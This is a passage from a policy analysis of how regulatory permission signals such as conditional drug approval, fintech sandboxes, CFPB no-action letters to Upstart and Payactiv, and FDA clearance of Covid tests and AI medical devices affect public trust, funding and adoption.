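A disclaimer can also fail to prevent misunderstanding. Luke Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,597 cancer patients about a form of conditional approval that a bill would create for diseases with unmet needs, as Craven reported in *Patients may not understand evidentiary differences for conditionally approved drugs* (2026). The patients read the bill's wording, which explained that the drug was conditionally approved for a limited population, that it did not have full approval, and that the FDA might withdraw the conditional approval at short notice. Even so, 52 percent believed that the drug had been extensively tested for safety, and only 13 percent believed that it had not. For effectiveness, the figures were 56 and 12 percent. Fifty-eight percent expected the drug to control their cancer.

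There was no comparison group, so the disclaimer may have helped a little. Its wording may explain why it did not help more. It describes the drug's legal status but not how much testing had been done, so readers have to know already that conditional approval requires less evidence. The statements that worked better in the other experiments mentioned the missing evidence directly.

Disclaimers on no-action letters are usually legal. The CFPB, for example, barred companies from claiming its endorsement, which gave customers no information about testing. A company that gets a state waiver for a medical chatbot could likewise tell users, accurately, that the state has not licensed the chatbot and may end the trial early. Going by the cancer survey, many users would still assume that somebody had tested it thoroughly. It would probably help more to tell them that nobody has measured how often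 it misses a dangerous drug interaction.

The FDA tested disclosures about accelerated approval, in which it approves a drug based on a surrogate measure and the company must confirm the benefit later. Members of the public looked at a website for an invented drug. The site had no disclosure, a disclosure in the technical wording of physicians' labels, or one in simpler language (FDA, 2022). The simpler version helped people understand the approval, but their understanding of the disclosure was still "low" overall, according to Craven (2021) in *FDA to study disclosure information for accelerated approval products in oncology*.

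Even a good explanation has no effect on people who never see it. When the FDA examined 26 consumer websites for drugs with accelerated approval, 73 percent had a disclosure, and 68 percent of those disclosures mentioned that the clinical benefit was unknown, so about half of the sites left out the most important fact. In FDA experiments on very short online drug advertisements, few participants clicked on a link to the risks when they first saw the advertisement. They were more likely to recognize a serious risk if the advertisement itself mentioned it. Customers are likely to miss the terms of a no-action letter too, since they usually hear about the letter from a headline or a sales pitch and would have to look up the terms themselves.

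Doctors could tell patients about the gaps, and Cherla's participants used and trusted doctors more than any other source of information about drugs. But in the survey *Physician-Patient Communication about Novel Drugs and High-Risk Medical Devices*, fewer than half of the physicians reported telling patients when a drug's approval rested on a surrogate measure, and at least a third did not consider it relevant.

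### From approved drugs to weaker permission

In the experiments on "breakthrough", Zenova and conditional approval, everyone read about a drug that the FDA had already allowed in some form. The researchers varied the words around the permission, or asked how people interpreted it. They did not compare the same drug with and without permission, so we cannot tell from their results how much trust the permission itself added. A direct test for no-action letters would describe one product to three groups. One would hear nothing about a regulator, another that staff did not plan to take enforcement action, and the third that the agency had approved the product.

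Without such a test, it is hard to say whether people over-read a no-action letter more or less than an approval. Approval involves a judgment about benefits and harms, so a person who takes it as a sign of safety is partly right. A letter about securities registration provides no basis for that conclusion, so the error could be larger. But "no-action letter" is a less familiar phrase than "FDA-approved", and many people may ignore the letter or find its name slightly alarming.

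People's answers about an invented drug are also only a rough guide to what they would do. Krishnamurti's online volunteers read a few sentences about a disease that most of them presumably did not have, whereas a real patient has a doctor, an insurer and time to think, and can ask questions. This is a bigger problem for the percentages who say they would take the drug than for the findings about beliefs, such as whether a drug has been proven to save lives.

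Chen's survey also asked cancer patients whether they would join a clinical trial. If no effective treatment was available, 56 percent said they were likely to join, compared with only 37 percent if they could get a conditionally approved drug. These are again stated intentions, but they fit the difficulty companies have had in recruiting patients for trials after an accelerated approval. Some of the patients who would prefer the drug may believe that testing is already finished. If so, their misunderstanding of the approval would delay the evidence that the FDA was still waiting for.

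## Do no-action letters and sandboxes bring financial firms money and customers sooner?

Financial firms seem to raise money sooner after entering a regulatory sandbox, but researchers have not shown that they win customers sooner. Most of the evidence comes from the UK, where the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) publishes the names of the firms it admits, so researchers can track them. Investors in these firms actually invested, whereas volunteers in the drug surveys only said what they would do. No-action letters have been so rare in American consumer finance that the evidence on them comes mainly from one lender, Upstart.

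### Funding after entry to the UK sandbox

Between November 2016 and April 2019, the FCA admitted 118 firms to its sandbox in five groups. Each firm had a case officer, who helped it design a test on a limited number of customers and complete the paperwork for a license. After about six months, the firm reported its results and left.

FCA officials choose sandbox firms they consider innovative and good for consumers, so simply comparing these firms with other start-ups would exaggerate the sandbox's benefit. In *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020) therefore first compared sandbox firms with each other. Firms in later groups had also satisfied the FCA but had not yet received its help. The estimated effect is the change in firms' fundraising after they entered, minus the change over the same period among firms still waiting. For example, if early entrants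 went from raising money in 6 percent of quarters to 10 percent, while firms still waiting went from 6 to 7 percent, the estimated effect would be 3 percentage points.

In data on 56 firms from 2014 to mid-2019, a firm's chance of raising money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points after it entered a sandbox, an increase of about 50 percent over the average chance of 6.1 percent. The amount raised went up by about 15 percent, or $700,000 for a deal of average size. Comparing 54 of these firms with 158 that never entered but were similar in age, industry, location and the sex of the chief executive gave almost the same results.

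The 15 percent figure is harder to interpret than the 50 percent. Cornelli and colleagues used logarithms of the amounts raised, but most firms raise nothing in most quarters, and zero has no logarithm. So they added one to every amount, which makes the estimated effect depend on the unit of money. Suppose entry leads to 3.1 more fundraising quarters in every hundred, each bringing in $4.7 million, the average deal. The average logarithm rises by 0.05 if we count in millions of dollars, which looks like a 5 percent increase, but by 0.48 if we count in single dollars, which looks like 48 percent. Other statistical methods that allow for the zeros also gave a positive effect, so the direction is more reliable than the size.

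Fundraising rose in the first quarter after firms entered the sandbox. The increase peaked in the third quarter and faded after about two years. Before they entered, early entrants had not been raising more than later ones, which makes it less likely that they were simply better firms. But the sandbox may still not have caused the increase. A start-up that is nearly ready to launch has reasons to apply to the sandbox and look for investors in the same few months, and this would not show up in its earlier fundraising.

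The journal version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), reports that entering the sandbox also had significant positive effects on survival and patenting. The effect on survival may partly result from the funding, since a start-up with investors' money can stay open for a while with few customers.

### Why investors responded

Cornelli and colleagues considered three explanations. Entering the sandbox might bring a firm publicity. It might act as a "stamp of approval" by showing investors that officials found the firm promising. Or it might lower the firm's regulatory costs, because the case officer gives advice that a lawyer would charge for.

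The gains were larger among younger and smaller firms, about which investors know least. The number of first-time investors in a deal rose by 30 percent, and a larger share of them came from the United States. This fits the stamp-of-approval explanation, since distant investors who have never dealt with a firm have the most use for someone else's judgment. Firms whose chief executive had a background in law or finance gained less, as we would expect if the advice was part of the benefit.

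Cornelli and colleagues reject publicity as the whole explanation because they would expect it to help all firms equally. However, they concede in a note that publicity might help little-known firms most, which would produce much the same pattern as a stamp of approval.

The sandbox combines selection, publicity, advice and sometimes relief from rules, and Cornelli and colleagues measured their combined effect. A no-action letter usually comes without a case officer, so it may increase a firm's funding less. Much of the sandbox's benefit might come from ordinary advice from officials rather than from relaxed rules. *Regulatory Sandboxes* (Allen, 2025) cites a 2019 report by a United Nations adviser's office and a Cambridge research center, which concluded that regulators could settle most of the questions raised in sandbox tests without a live test.

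### Better firms or a helpful program?

Hellmann and colleagues studied the same five groups. For each sandbox firm, they randomly picked one high-growth start-up founded in the same industry and year. They found some evidence that the sandbox selects better firms, but no evidence that it improves them.

The sandbox firms had 22 employees on average and raised money in 17.4 percent of quarters, compared with 11 employees and 12.8 percent of quarters for the matched firms. But the sandbox firms raised money slightly less often after entering the sandbox (16.2 percent of quarters) than before (19.6 percent). Hellmann and colleagues could not distinguish this change from zero after adjusting for industry, date, age and location.

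| | Cornelli and colleagues | Hellmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox firms in the main funding comparison | 56 | 38 |
| Compared with | Sandbox firms that entered later | 38 outside firms from the same industry and year |
| Period | 2014 to mid-2019 | Up to three years before and after entry |
| Change in the quarterly chance of raising money | Up 3.1 points | Down about 1 point, indistinguishable from zero |
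| Effect may vary with the firm's age and location | Yes | No |

The two results conflict less than they appear to. Hellmann and colleagues had only 38 sandbox firms, so their estimate is very imprecise. Their published figures are compatible with anything from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 6, a range that includes the 3.1-point rise. They also averaged the effect over up to three years after entry. If the benefit comes mostly in the first few quarters, as Cornelli and colleagues found, averaging over that long would dilute it.

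Hellmann and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results may differ partly because of their statistical models. Cornelli and colleagues let the effect of entering a sandbox vary with a firm's characteristics, while Hellmann and colleagues only adjusted for those characteristics. The choice of comparison firms probably doesn't explain the difference, because Hellmann and colleagues found no gain even when they compared sandbox firms only with each other. A small, early boost to funding remains plausible, but much of the gap between sandbox firms and other start-ups probably existed before the firms entered the sandbox.

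The evidence for selection is stronger than it first appears, because the matched firms came from a commercial list of start-ups that had already shown some success, for example by attracting an investor. Sandbox firms did not have to be on that list, yet they were still larger and raised money more often.

Hellmann and colleagues' main finding is that when a firm entered the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in its industry two to three quarters later, and more of the industry's other start-ups raised money after four quarters. Rivals may have learned what the FCA would accept or hurried to keep up. Officials may also have chosen firms from industries that were about to grow anyway. The effect on fundraising was significant in only one of the four later quarters the researchers tested, so it could be due to chance.

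If these spillovers are real, they violate Cornelli and colleagues' assumption that one firm's fundraising does not affect another's. Firms still waiting to enter the sandbox, or similar firms that never did, would have gained too, so comparing sandbox firms with them would understate the sandbox's benefit.

### From funding to customers

Neither group of researchers counted customers. Cornelli and colleagues say too little time had passed to assess the effects on consumers or financial stability. A start-up may raise several million dollars while still testing its product on a few hundred people, and it may never launch widely. Headcount is a somewhat better sign of growth than funding. The sandbox firms in Hellmann and colleagues' sample had an average of 19 employees before entry and 25 after, but that difference could be due to chance.

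Some sandbox firms failed, as eMarketer reports in *More than one-fifth of fintechs in the UK regulator's sandbox have collapsed*. Many fintechs (companies that use new technology to provide financial services) fail, so this does not contradict the finding that entering the sandbox improved survival.

An attempt at an international sandbox shows how few applicants may reach customers. Allen reports that a network of financial regulators received 38 applications for tests in more than one country, beginning in October 2020. Nine firms passed the assessment and two began live tests. Applicants had to satisfy every country's entry rules, so getting in was much harder than for the UK sandbox.

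The best evidence that a sandbox can bring in customers comes from interviews. Fahy (2021), in *Regulator Reputation and Stakeholder Participation*, spoke to senior managers at 21 UK fintechs, 15 of them current or former sandbox firms. One said that being in the sandbox reassured a very cautious business partner enough to go live with the product. Others said that partners and possible investors had pressed them to apply. Fahy had invited 520 firms, so those that took part were probably more interested in the sandbox than most. Still, the interviews show how permission can lead to adoption when a start-up sells through an established company.

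Funding data also don't measure harm to customers. Allen cites the law professor Doug Sarro, who examined how Canadian securities regulators handled crypto trading platforms. He found that the regulators kept using their sandbox tools to oversee the platforms long after the firms had officially left the sandbox. The regulators tended to act on a risk only when it resembled one they already knew, or when customers had suffered enough harm to attract public attention. A researcher who counted only funding would have recorded those platforms as successes. However, Sarro's research doesn't include a rate of harm that could be compared with the rate for platforms outside a sandbox.

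### Undeserved credibility and "riskwashing"

Allen worries that regulators become "cheerleaders" for the firms they admit. Officials who choose a firm and spend months helping it are partly responsible for its success, which makes it harder for them to judge the firm objectively. Firms left out may also find it harder to compete. Hellmann and colleagues found that other firms in the industry did better, which is evidence against this second concern but doesn't address the one about objectivity.

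Brown and Piroska (2021), in *Governing Fintech and Fintech as Governance*, accuse the UK sandbox of "riskwashing", a term based on "greenwashing". Riskwashing is when a financial regulator makes a product seem less risky by doing only a narrow or superficial risk assessment.

They give three reasons to expect this from a sandbox. First, a small test on selected customers cannot show what happens when a product spreads through the financial system. For example, a trial of one lending app would not show what happens if most lenders adopt the same model and a recession makes it reject everyone at once. Second, the firm and the regulator discuss the product largely in private, so outsiders hear a selective account. Third, officials help shape the product, so they cannot judge it independently at the end.

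The FCA says it makes the tests safer. In a 2017 review of its sandbox, which Allen quotes, it said it had "worked with firms to develop bespoke safeguards for tests". Brown and Piroska themselves list some of these safeguards, which might require firms to hold extra capital, hire experts to try to break into their systems, or have a qualified adviser check automated financial advice. The FCA also limits the number of customers, who must give informed consent or be financially sophisticated, and requires firms to cover customers' losses.

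That is a good answer for the people in the test. It also weakens the third reason for riskwashing, because officials who help design a product can make it safer, even if they can also become less impartial about it. It does not address the first reason, because safeguards for a few hundred customers are weak evidence of how safe a product with a million customers would be.

Brown and Piroska worked from official documents and other people's writing, after the FCA's sandbox team declined to answer their detailed questions. They did not measure how risky people thought a product was or how risky it turned out to be, and they would need both measurements to show that riskwashing had happened.

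Fahy's interviews support part of the argument. Ten of the 21 managers said they wanted to enter the sandbox for their firm's reputation. Some sold products that needed no license, so they used the sandbox to show that their products were legal. In her separate questionnaire, only 8 of 36 respondents gave reputation as a reason, and twice as many wanted to reduce risks to customers. The managers she interviewed said everyone knows admission is not an endorsement, but they also described it as a credential that would win over banks and investors.

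Investors are probably right to think a sandbox firm is more promising than the average start-up, because the FCA looks for real innovation and the firms were larger to begin with. But customers read too much into admission to the sandbox if they think it means the product has proved safe, especially when the test has only just begun.

### Upstart's no-action letter

Upstart runs an online platform where banks and other lenders offer personal loans. It launched the loans in 2014. Its AI model estimates whether a person will repay, using ordinary credit information and details such as education and employment. Upstart hoped the added details would help people with short credit histories, but using them also created a legal risk. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and other characteristics, and education can be closely related to race.

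In September 2017, Upstart received the CFPB's first no-action letter. The letter covered enforcement of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act for the model described in Upstart's application. In its announcement, *Supporting consumer-friendly innovation*, the CFPB said it was not endorsing any of the variables or techniques in the model. Upstart called the letter "a significant leap forward for the lending industry".

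In return, according to the CFPB, Upstart agreed to report regularly to the Bureau on the loan applications it received, how it decided which to approve, how it would reduce risks to consumers, and whether the model expanded credit for people lenders had traditionally underserved.

The Bureau published the first results in August 2019. The model approved 27 percent more applicants than a traditional model would have, at interest rates 16 percent lower on average. It approved about twice as many people with slightly weak credit scores, 32 percent more applicants under 25, and 13 percent more people with incomes below $50,000. RegReport's *Bureau asserts use of 'alternative data' by one firm reaped benefits* (2019) quotes the Bureau's statement that the results showed "no disparities that require further fair lending analysis under the compliance plan".

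Upstart ran these tests on its own data, as Wiley Connect's *CFPB Highlights Innovative Uses of Data and Machine Learning in Credit* points out. The "traditional model" was also hypothetical. Upstart explains in its 2020 application for a new no-action letter that it built the model by approximating the variables in simple lending models. The size of the improvement therefore depends on how good Upstart made that model.

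Upstart and NAFCU, a credit union trade group, soon gave the results more authority than the Bureau had, although people in the industry had more reason than most to read the terms. Upstart's announcement introduced the results with the words "According to the CFPB". NAFCU's *CFPB publishes update on credit access* called them the Bureau's testing results and said that Upstart had widened access to credit without triggering fair lending risks. The Bureau had said only that the figures did not call for further analysis under the plan it had agreed with the company.

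The first letter was due to expire in 2020. The Bureau extended it to December 1 and issued a new one on November 30 that required more testing and reporting. Upstart's shares began trading on Nasdaq on December 16, and the company was initially worth $1.88 billion. In 2021 its bank partners made 1.3 million loans through the platform, worth $11.8 billion, or about $9,000 each.

Around the time of the stock listing, several nonprofits objected to Upstart's use of educational history, including which university an applicant attended. Upstart agreed to let an independent monitor, the law firm Relman Colfax, assess whether the model complied with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The monitor found "statistically and practically significant" disadvantages for Black applicants in approval decisions, according to the CFPB's *Policy Statement on No-Action Letters* of January 2025. The monitor and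 Upstart then could not agree on how to assess compliance, and the monitor ended the relationship. Its final report came out after the no-action letter had ended.

The monitor's finding may not contradict the 2019 results, because a new model can improve on a traditional one and still leave a disparity between groups. Suppose a traditional model approves 30 percent of Black applicants and 50 percent of white applicants, while a new model approves 40 and 60 percent. The new model approves more applicants from both groups, but Black applicants are still less likely than white applicants to get a loan.

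A disparity also doesn't prove that a lender broke the law. As Upstart explained in its application, the legal questions are whether the lender has a sufficient business reason for the disparity, and whether another method would meet the same need with a smaller disparity. Answering the second question requires deciding how much accuracy a lender should give up to reduce the disparity. The no-action letter had not settled whether Upstart complied with the law, and the question remained open after the impasse.

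The letter ended because Upstart wanted to change its model. On April 13, 2022, the company told the CFPB that it intended to add a significant number of new variables. Officials wanted time to examine them, so Upstart asked to end the letter, according to the CFPB. The agency agreed on June 8, which freed Upstart from that review. By then, Upstart preferred changing its model quickly to keeping the letter's protection. A permission signal that helps a company launch sooner can therefore slow it down later if officials must review each important change.

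### Did the letter make Upstart the leader?

In its 2025 statement, the CFPB says that other companies had similar models, but that Upstart "became a leader in this market after receiving the NAL [no-action letter]". It also says that outside observers seem to have taken the letter as an endorsement, citing *Invisible Primes*, a 2021 paper by Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael, as an example. The CFPB made these points while explaining why it wanted stricter conditions for letters, so it had a reason to emphasize the letter's influence.

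A bank that lends through Upstart has good reason to care about such a letter, because the bank may have to answer for it if the model discriminates. The Bureau had expected such letters to reassure business partners, and Upstart told the Bureau that the first letter had been "very valuable" in dealing with legal uncertainty. These are reasons to think that the letter helped, but they don't show that Upstart would have fallen behind without it.

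Upstart had been arranging loans for three years before its first no-action letter. By late 2020 it had released nine major versions of its model, and it reported that the model's accuracy advantage over a traditional one had grown by an average of 1.34 percent a month since 2014. All its lending partners used the same model, which Upstart trained on data from every loan, so each new partner improved the product for the others. Very low US interest rates in 2020 and 2021 also made it easier to fund loans. Any of these factors could explain much of the growth by 2021, four years after the first letter.

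The growing supply of data may have amplified the letter's effect. If the letter persuaded a few banks to join in 2018 instead of 2020, the model would have had two more years of their loans to train on, and a small early advantage could have become a large one. To test this, researchers would need to know when each bank joined, whether the letter influenced its decision, and how quickly similar lenders without a letter grew. The letter's end in 2022 is not a clean test, because interest rates rose rapidly that year and would have reduced lending anyway.

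The stock listing is also weak evidence. Upstart's shares began trading only 16 days after the new letter, and companies usually prepare a listing for months, so the letter cannot have been the reason Upstart decided to list. It may have made the shares more attractive, since investors would otherwise have had to consider that the company's protection had just expired.

Upstart has a good case that its model helped borrowers. For 2019, it reported approving 44 percent more applicants than its hypothetical traditional model would have, at interest rates 4.79 percentage points lower. It also reported that losses on one set of loans were about half of what a credit rating agency had predicted, which is more convincing because the prediction came from outside the company. But if the model is good, it is harder to credit the no-action letter for its success, since banks might have adopted it anyway.

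### Payactiv's sandbox approval

Payactiv lets employees draw their earned wages before payday. It arranges this with employers and recovers the money from the next paycheck. In December 2020, the CFPB approved the product under its sandbox policy, which gave Payactiv a temporary safe harbor from liability under the Truth in Lending Act. The CFPB gave no other company of this kind such an approval.

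On June 3, 2022, the Bureau told Payactiv it was considering ending the approval because the company had made public statements "wrongly suggesting a CFPB endorsement of its products", according to the CFPB. Less than three weeks later, Payactiv told the Bureau that it planned to change its fees. The approval covered only the existing product, so the company would have needed permission for the change. Like Upstart, it asked the Bureau to end the approval so that it could act more quickly. The Bureau ended it on June 30, and never had to decide whether to do so because of the public statements.

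Payactiv's behavior makes sense if it thought customers or employers would value an official endorsement. The Bureau published no figures on how many people saw the statements or signed up because of them, so we don't know whether the implied endorsement brought Payactiv any customers. We know only that officials thought it was misleading enough to put the approval at risk.

The Bureau later cited both companies to justify the stricter terms of its short-lived 2025 policies, including a ban on advertising a letter.

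## Does permission speed the use of drugs, tests and medical software?

Permission greatly sped up the sale of Covid-19 antibody tests in the United States. Its effect on prescriptions of the drug hydroxychloroquine is hard to detect, and many AI medical devices generate few insurance claims even after the FDA has cleared them. In medicine, researchers can count the tests on sale, the prescriptions pharmacies fill and the claims insurers receive. These measures are closer to actual use than a start-up's fundraising is.

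### Antibody tests sold without review

An antibody test looks for signs of a past infection in a person's blood. In early 2020, Americans had trouble getting tests for current Covid-19 infections, so many wanted to find out whether they had already had the disease. Normally the FDA had to authorize an antibody test before anyone could sell it. On March 16, 2020, it announced that it would not object if manufacturers sold tests they had validated themselves (West, Kobokovich et al., *Antibody (Serology) Tests for COVID-19*, 2021). Under this enforcement discretion for a whole class of products, a manufacturer only had to notify the agency, which then listed the test on its website.

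The number of antibody tests on the market rose from 37 at the end of March to about 164 a month later, according to MD+DI, a trade magazine for device makers. The FDA issued the first emergency use authorization for an antibody test on April 1, and only 13 tests had one by May 22, according to *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus*. Comparing the two counts exaggerates the policy's effect somewhat, since a company that could already sell its test had little reason to hurry its application. Still, more than 100 extra tests probably could not have reached the market in April if each had needed authorization.

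Many of the antibody tests were poor. The city of Laredo, Texas, spent $500,000 on tests with an advertised specificity of 97 percent, but the true figure was close to 20 percent. Specificity is the share of people without antibodies who correctly test negative. If 1,000 people take a test, and 50 of them have had the disease, the test might detect 45 of those 50. At 97 percent specificity, about 29 of the other 950 people also test positive, so 61 percent of the positive results are right. At 20 percent specificity, 760 of them test positive, and less than 6 percent of the positive results are right. People who wrongly believe they are immune may take fewer precautions.

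Laredo's officials also made a separate mistake. They hoped to diagnose current infections, which antibody tests cannot reliably do.

Buyers could easily mistake the FDA's list for a stronger endorsement than it was. West and colleagues argue that it gave untested products undeserved legitimacy, and they report that some manufacturers claimed FDA approval when the agency had not reviewed their tests. One company, Bodysphere, falsely said it had an emergency use authorization. West and colleagues did not measure how many buyers saw the list or believed the claims, so we can't say how many sales resulted from these misunderstandings and how many from eagerness to have a test.

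On May 4, the FDA tightened the policy. Manufacturers now had to send the agency their data within ten days of notifying it, and a test had to correctly identify at least 90 percent of positive samples and 95 percent of negative ones. Manufacturers could show this with as few as 30 positive and 75 negative samples. A test that was right about 72 of the 75 negative samples would pass, although its true accuracy on negative samples could plausibly be as low as 89 percent. The National Cancer Institute also began checking tests independently, and in June the FDA withdrew one company's authorization after its test performed poorly.

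By the spring of 2021, the FDA had barred 240 of the unreviewed tests from distribution, but it never recalled those that companies had already sold. Quartz reports that the FDA also sent warning letters to 15 companies and put 88 foreign firms on a list for import inspections.

In *The FDA's Experience with Covid-19 Antibody Tests* (2021), senior FDA officials Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel called the March policy "flawed" and said that, in hindsight, they would have required review from the start. They also blamed government officials for promoting the tests as a way to reopen the economy, according to the trade news site MedTech Dive. West and colleagues counted 45 mentions of antibody testing in White House briefings, and 113 members of Congress urged the health department to deploy the tests quickly.

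Shuren and Stenzel conceded that other factors may have driven the flood of tests, but wrote that "our March 16 policy allowed it to happen". That seems right. Demand did not depend on the FDA, since Britain, Slovakia and Denmark also bought huge numbers of bad tests and the FDA's policy did not apply there. But the agency could have kept tests off the US market until someone had checked them.

The argument for acting quickly in March was reasonable, because a good test that arrives two months early can help health officials see how far a disease has spread. People also learn about a product from early use if somebody collects the results, as in Gans's model of learning by doing. But independent checks of the antibody tests came only after the market had filled up, so buyers often learned about a test's faults after paying for it.

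### Hydroxychloroquine

Hydroxychloroquine is an old drug for malaria, lupus and rheumatoid arthritis. Because the FDA had approved it for other conditions, doctors could already prescribe it for Covid-19. Fox News programs discussed it on March 16 and 18, 2020, and President Trump called it a "potential game changer" on March 19, according to *Expert Credibility and Sentiment in Infodemiology of Hydroxychloroquine's Efficacy*. On March 28, the FDA issued an emergency use authorization that covered only doses from the national stockpile for hospitalized patients.

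The table compares these events with new prescriptions for hydroxychloroquine and the related drug chloroquine. *Hydroxychloroquine and Chloroquine Prescribing Patterns by Provider Specialty* (Bull-Otterson, Gray and colleagues, 2020) estimated the numbers from retail pharmacy records. It counted a prescription as new if the patient had not received either drug in the previous 12 months.

| Month | New prescriptions, 2019 | New prescriptions, 2020 | 2020 compared with 2019 | Events in 2020 |
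|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 28,741 | 30,476 | 1.1 times | |
| March | 30,737 | 222,382 | 7.2 times | Trump's remark, March 19; authorization, March 28 |
| April | 31,748 | 106,184 | 3.3 times | FDA warns against use outside hospitals and trials, April 24 |
| May | 33,140 | 37,537 | 1.1 times | Federal treatment panel advises against the drug, May 12 |
| June | 29,871 | 38,803 | 1.3 times | FDA revokes the authorization, June 15 |

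The authorization came too late to explain most of the March surge, because only four days of the month remained. New prescriptions fell by more than half in April, the first full month after the authorization, and were nearly back to normal in May, before the FDA revoked it. Bull-Otterson and colleagues date the authorization to March 20, which would put it near the start of the surge, but the FDA's letter is dated March 28.

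The authorization also did not cover these prescriptions, which patients filled at ordinary pharmacies, so any effect on them would have to be indirect. For example, a doctor might have heard that the FDA had authorized the drug for hospital patients and taken that as evidence that it worked.

Specialists who rarely prescribed the drug, such as eye doctors and anesthesiologists, wrote 1,143 new prescriptions for it in February and 75,569 in March, so some doctors were clearly responding to something other than their usual experience. Television, the president, early research and frightened patients could all have influenced them, and monthly totals can't separate these causes.

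Other countries had surges too. In Australia, pharmacies dispensed 99 percent more hydroxychloroquine in March than expected from earlier months, according to *Changes in dispensing of medicines proposed for re-purposing*. In the Stockholm region, the number of people filling prescriptions for it more than tripled between early January and late March, then dropped in the first week of April, according to *A temporary regulation to manage an impending shortage*. The FDA doesn't regulate drugs in Australia or Sweden, so its authorization was not necessary for a surge. The authorization also came too late to cause much of the March increase in either place, even if news of it spread abroad.

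Many of the extra prescriptions probably went to people who already took the drug and feared a shortage. In the American pharmacy records, refills and switches between versions of the drugs made up 45 percent of the March increase over a year earlier. In Australia, existing patients accounted for 78 percent of the increase. Doctors at one large American health system wrote 571 prescriptions in March, up from an average of 266 a month. *Outpatient hydroxychloroquine prescribing at a large academic health system* reports that 169 of the 187 prescriptions written in the last eight days of the month continued an existing treatment, and only 2 mentioned Covid-19.

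The authorization may still have had an effect. Without it, prescriptions might have fallen faster in April, and some states' limits on prescribing may have hidden an increase in demand. The authorization may also have increased use inside hospitals, which the pharmacy records leave out. To measure that, researchers could compare daily use at hospitals that received stockpile doses with use at similar hospitals that did not. To measure the outpatient effect, they would need daily prescription counts around March 28, and would still have to separate the authorization's effect from that of the week's other news.

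### AI devices that few insurers pay for

Companies often need FDA clearance, a stronger permission signal than most, to sell medical AI in the United States. If permission were the main obstacle to adoption, clearance should lead to widespread use. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* by counting how often doctors billed insurers for using AI devices. The FDA had authorized more than 500 by then. Only the tools for coronary artery disease and for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, had more than 10,000 claims, according to a summary on the website of Digital Diagnostics, which makes retinopathy software.

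Use was much more likely in zip codes that had higher incomes, were in metropolitan areas or had academic medical centers. FDA clearance is the same in every zip code, so it cannot explain these differences. Money and local expertise are more likely reasons.

The FDA had authorized more than 1,200 AI devices by November 2025, according to its summary of an advisory committee meeting. Evidence on their use has lagged. Manatt's *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries* covers the federal insurance program for older and disabled people, but uses claims only through 2023. In 2026, the data company Serif Health examined 21 groups of AI-related procedures covering 48 billing codes. Several devices can share a code, but most of the 1,200 probably have no code of their own.

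Insurance claims undercount use because a hospital may use AI built into a scanner every day without billing separately for it. Serif Health points out that much clinical use is of this kind. The low numbers in Wu and colleagues' data show that few devices had become services that insurers often paid for, but some of the others may have been used heavily.

Insurance payment matters because a hospital must otherwise cover the cost from its own budget. The product in the earlier investment example cost 100 to launch. If insurers refuse to pay and it earns only 70, the company loses 30 even when it is certain of permission. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) notes that several types of digital health technology have struggled to get insurers to pay even after FDA authorization.

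Staff also have to fit the software into their work. To screen for diabetic retinopathy, a primary care clinic needs a camera, someone to photograph patients' eyes, and an eye doctor to see patients whose results look bad. A clinic without a camera cannot use the retinopathy software, however quickly the FDA clears it. Software that runs on a heart scan the hospital has already taken requires less change.

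A third obstacle is the lack of evidence that a device helps patients. The FDA clears many devices because they are substantially equivalent to an earlier device, so hospitals and insurers may learn little from clearance about whether patients will end up healthier. This can leave a company stuck, because it needs insurers to pay for the device so that it can reach patients and gather evidence, but insurers want the evidence before they pay.

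### The cost of being first

Permission can still matter to companies deciding whether to develop a device. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, found that the first company to seek FDA approval for a new kind of high-risk device waited 7.2 months, or 34 percent, longer than later companies. This implies waits of about 28 months for the first company and 21 for the others. Stern estimates that a delay of this length adds at least 7 percent to the total cost of bringing such a device to market.

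The first device likely takes longer because neither the company nor the officials know at first what evidence an application should contain, while later companies can copy what worked. Officials' need to understand an unfamiliar technology is a less likely explanation, since Stern found that approval times were largely unrelated to how new the technology was.

Such a delay should discourage small companies the most. A large manufacturer can rely on income from its other products for seven months, but a start-up with one product may run out of money, so it has a reason to let another company go first. If every small company waits, most new markets will open only if a large company goes first.

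Clearer guidance can reduce this problem without removing the review. According to a Smith School of Business report on a talk by Stern, timely guidance documents and better communication can clear up some of the uncertainty. In one small example, the FDA tightened its policy on antibody tests in May 2020 and a week later published templates showing manufacturers what data to submit. The number of authorized tests rose from 13 in late May to 40 commercial ones by August. The agency would have authorized more tests over the summer anyway, but the templates at least show that a regulator can help companies move faster while still reviewing their evidence.

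### What the FDA released from review in 2026

On January 6, 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support software and general wellness products without first asking for public comment. The software gives doctors and other health professionals recommendations about patients. General wellness products, such as fitness watches, help people live healthily and pose little risk. FDA commissioner Marty Makary said the changes would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. Gonzalez and Newberger point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) that neither guidance document specifically mentions AI.

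By statute, decision support software is not a medical device if it meets four criteria, one of which is that a health professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. According to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices*, the new guidance keeps those criteria but adds enforcement discretion for some software that gives only one recommendation.

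For example, a program that lists three possible antibiotics might already have been outside the FDA's authority, while one that named a single antibiotic was within it. The FDA now says it will not enforce its requirements against some programs that give a single recommendation. A company that relies on the statute has a firmer legal position than one that relies on enforcement discretion, because the FDA can change its enforcement policy but cannot repeal a statute.

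The wellness guidance covers some products that estimate blood glucose, blood pressure or oxygen levels. National Law Review reports that the FDA will not focus its oversight on them if they meet certain criteria, such as avoiding features that imply a diagnosis or tell people how to manage a disease. ArentFox Schiff says it remains unclear how thoroughly companies must check that the measurements are accurate. This could matter if a person with diabetes relies on a normal glucose reading from a watch, despite the product's stated purpose, and skips a proper test.

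Lawyers disagree about how much changed. Gonzalez and Newberger call the revisions "more than minor", while Honigman's *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* says they add some flexibility without rewriting the existing policies. Both can be right, because a small change in wording can free many products if many companies had stopped just short of the old limit.

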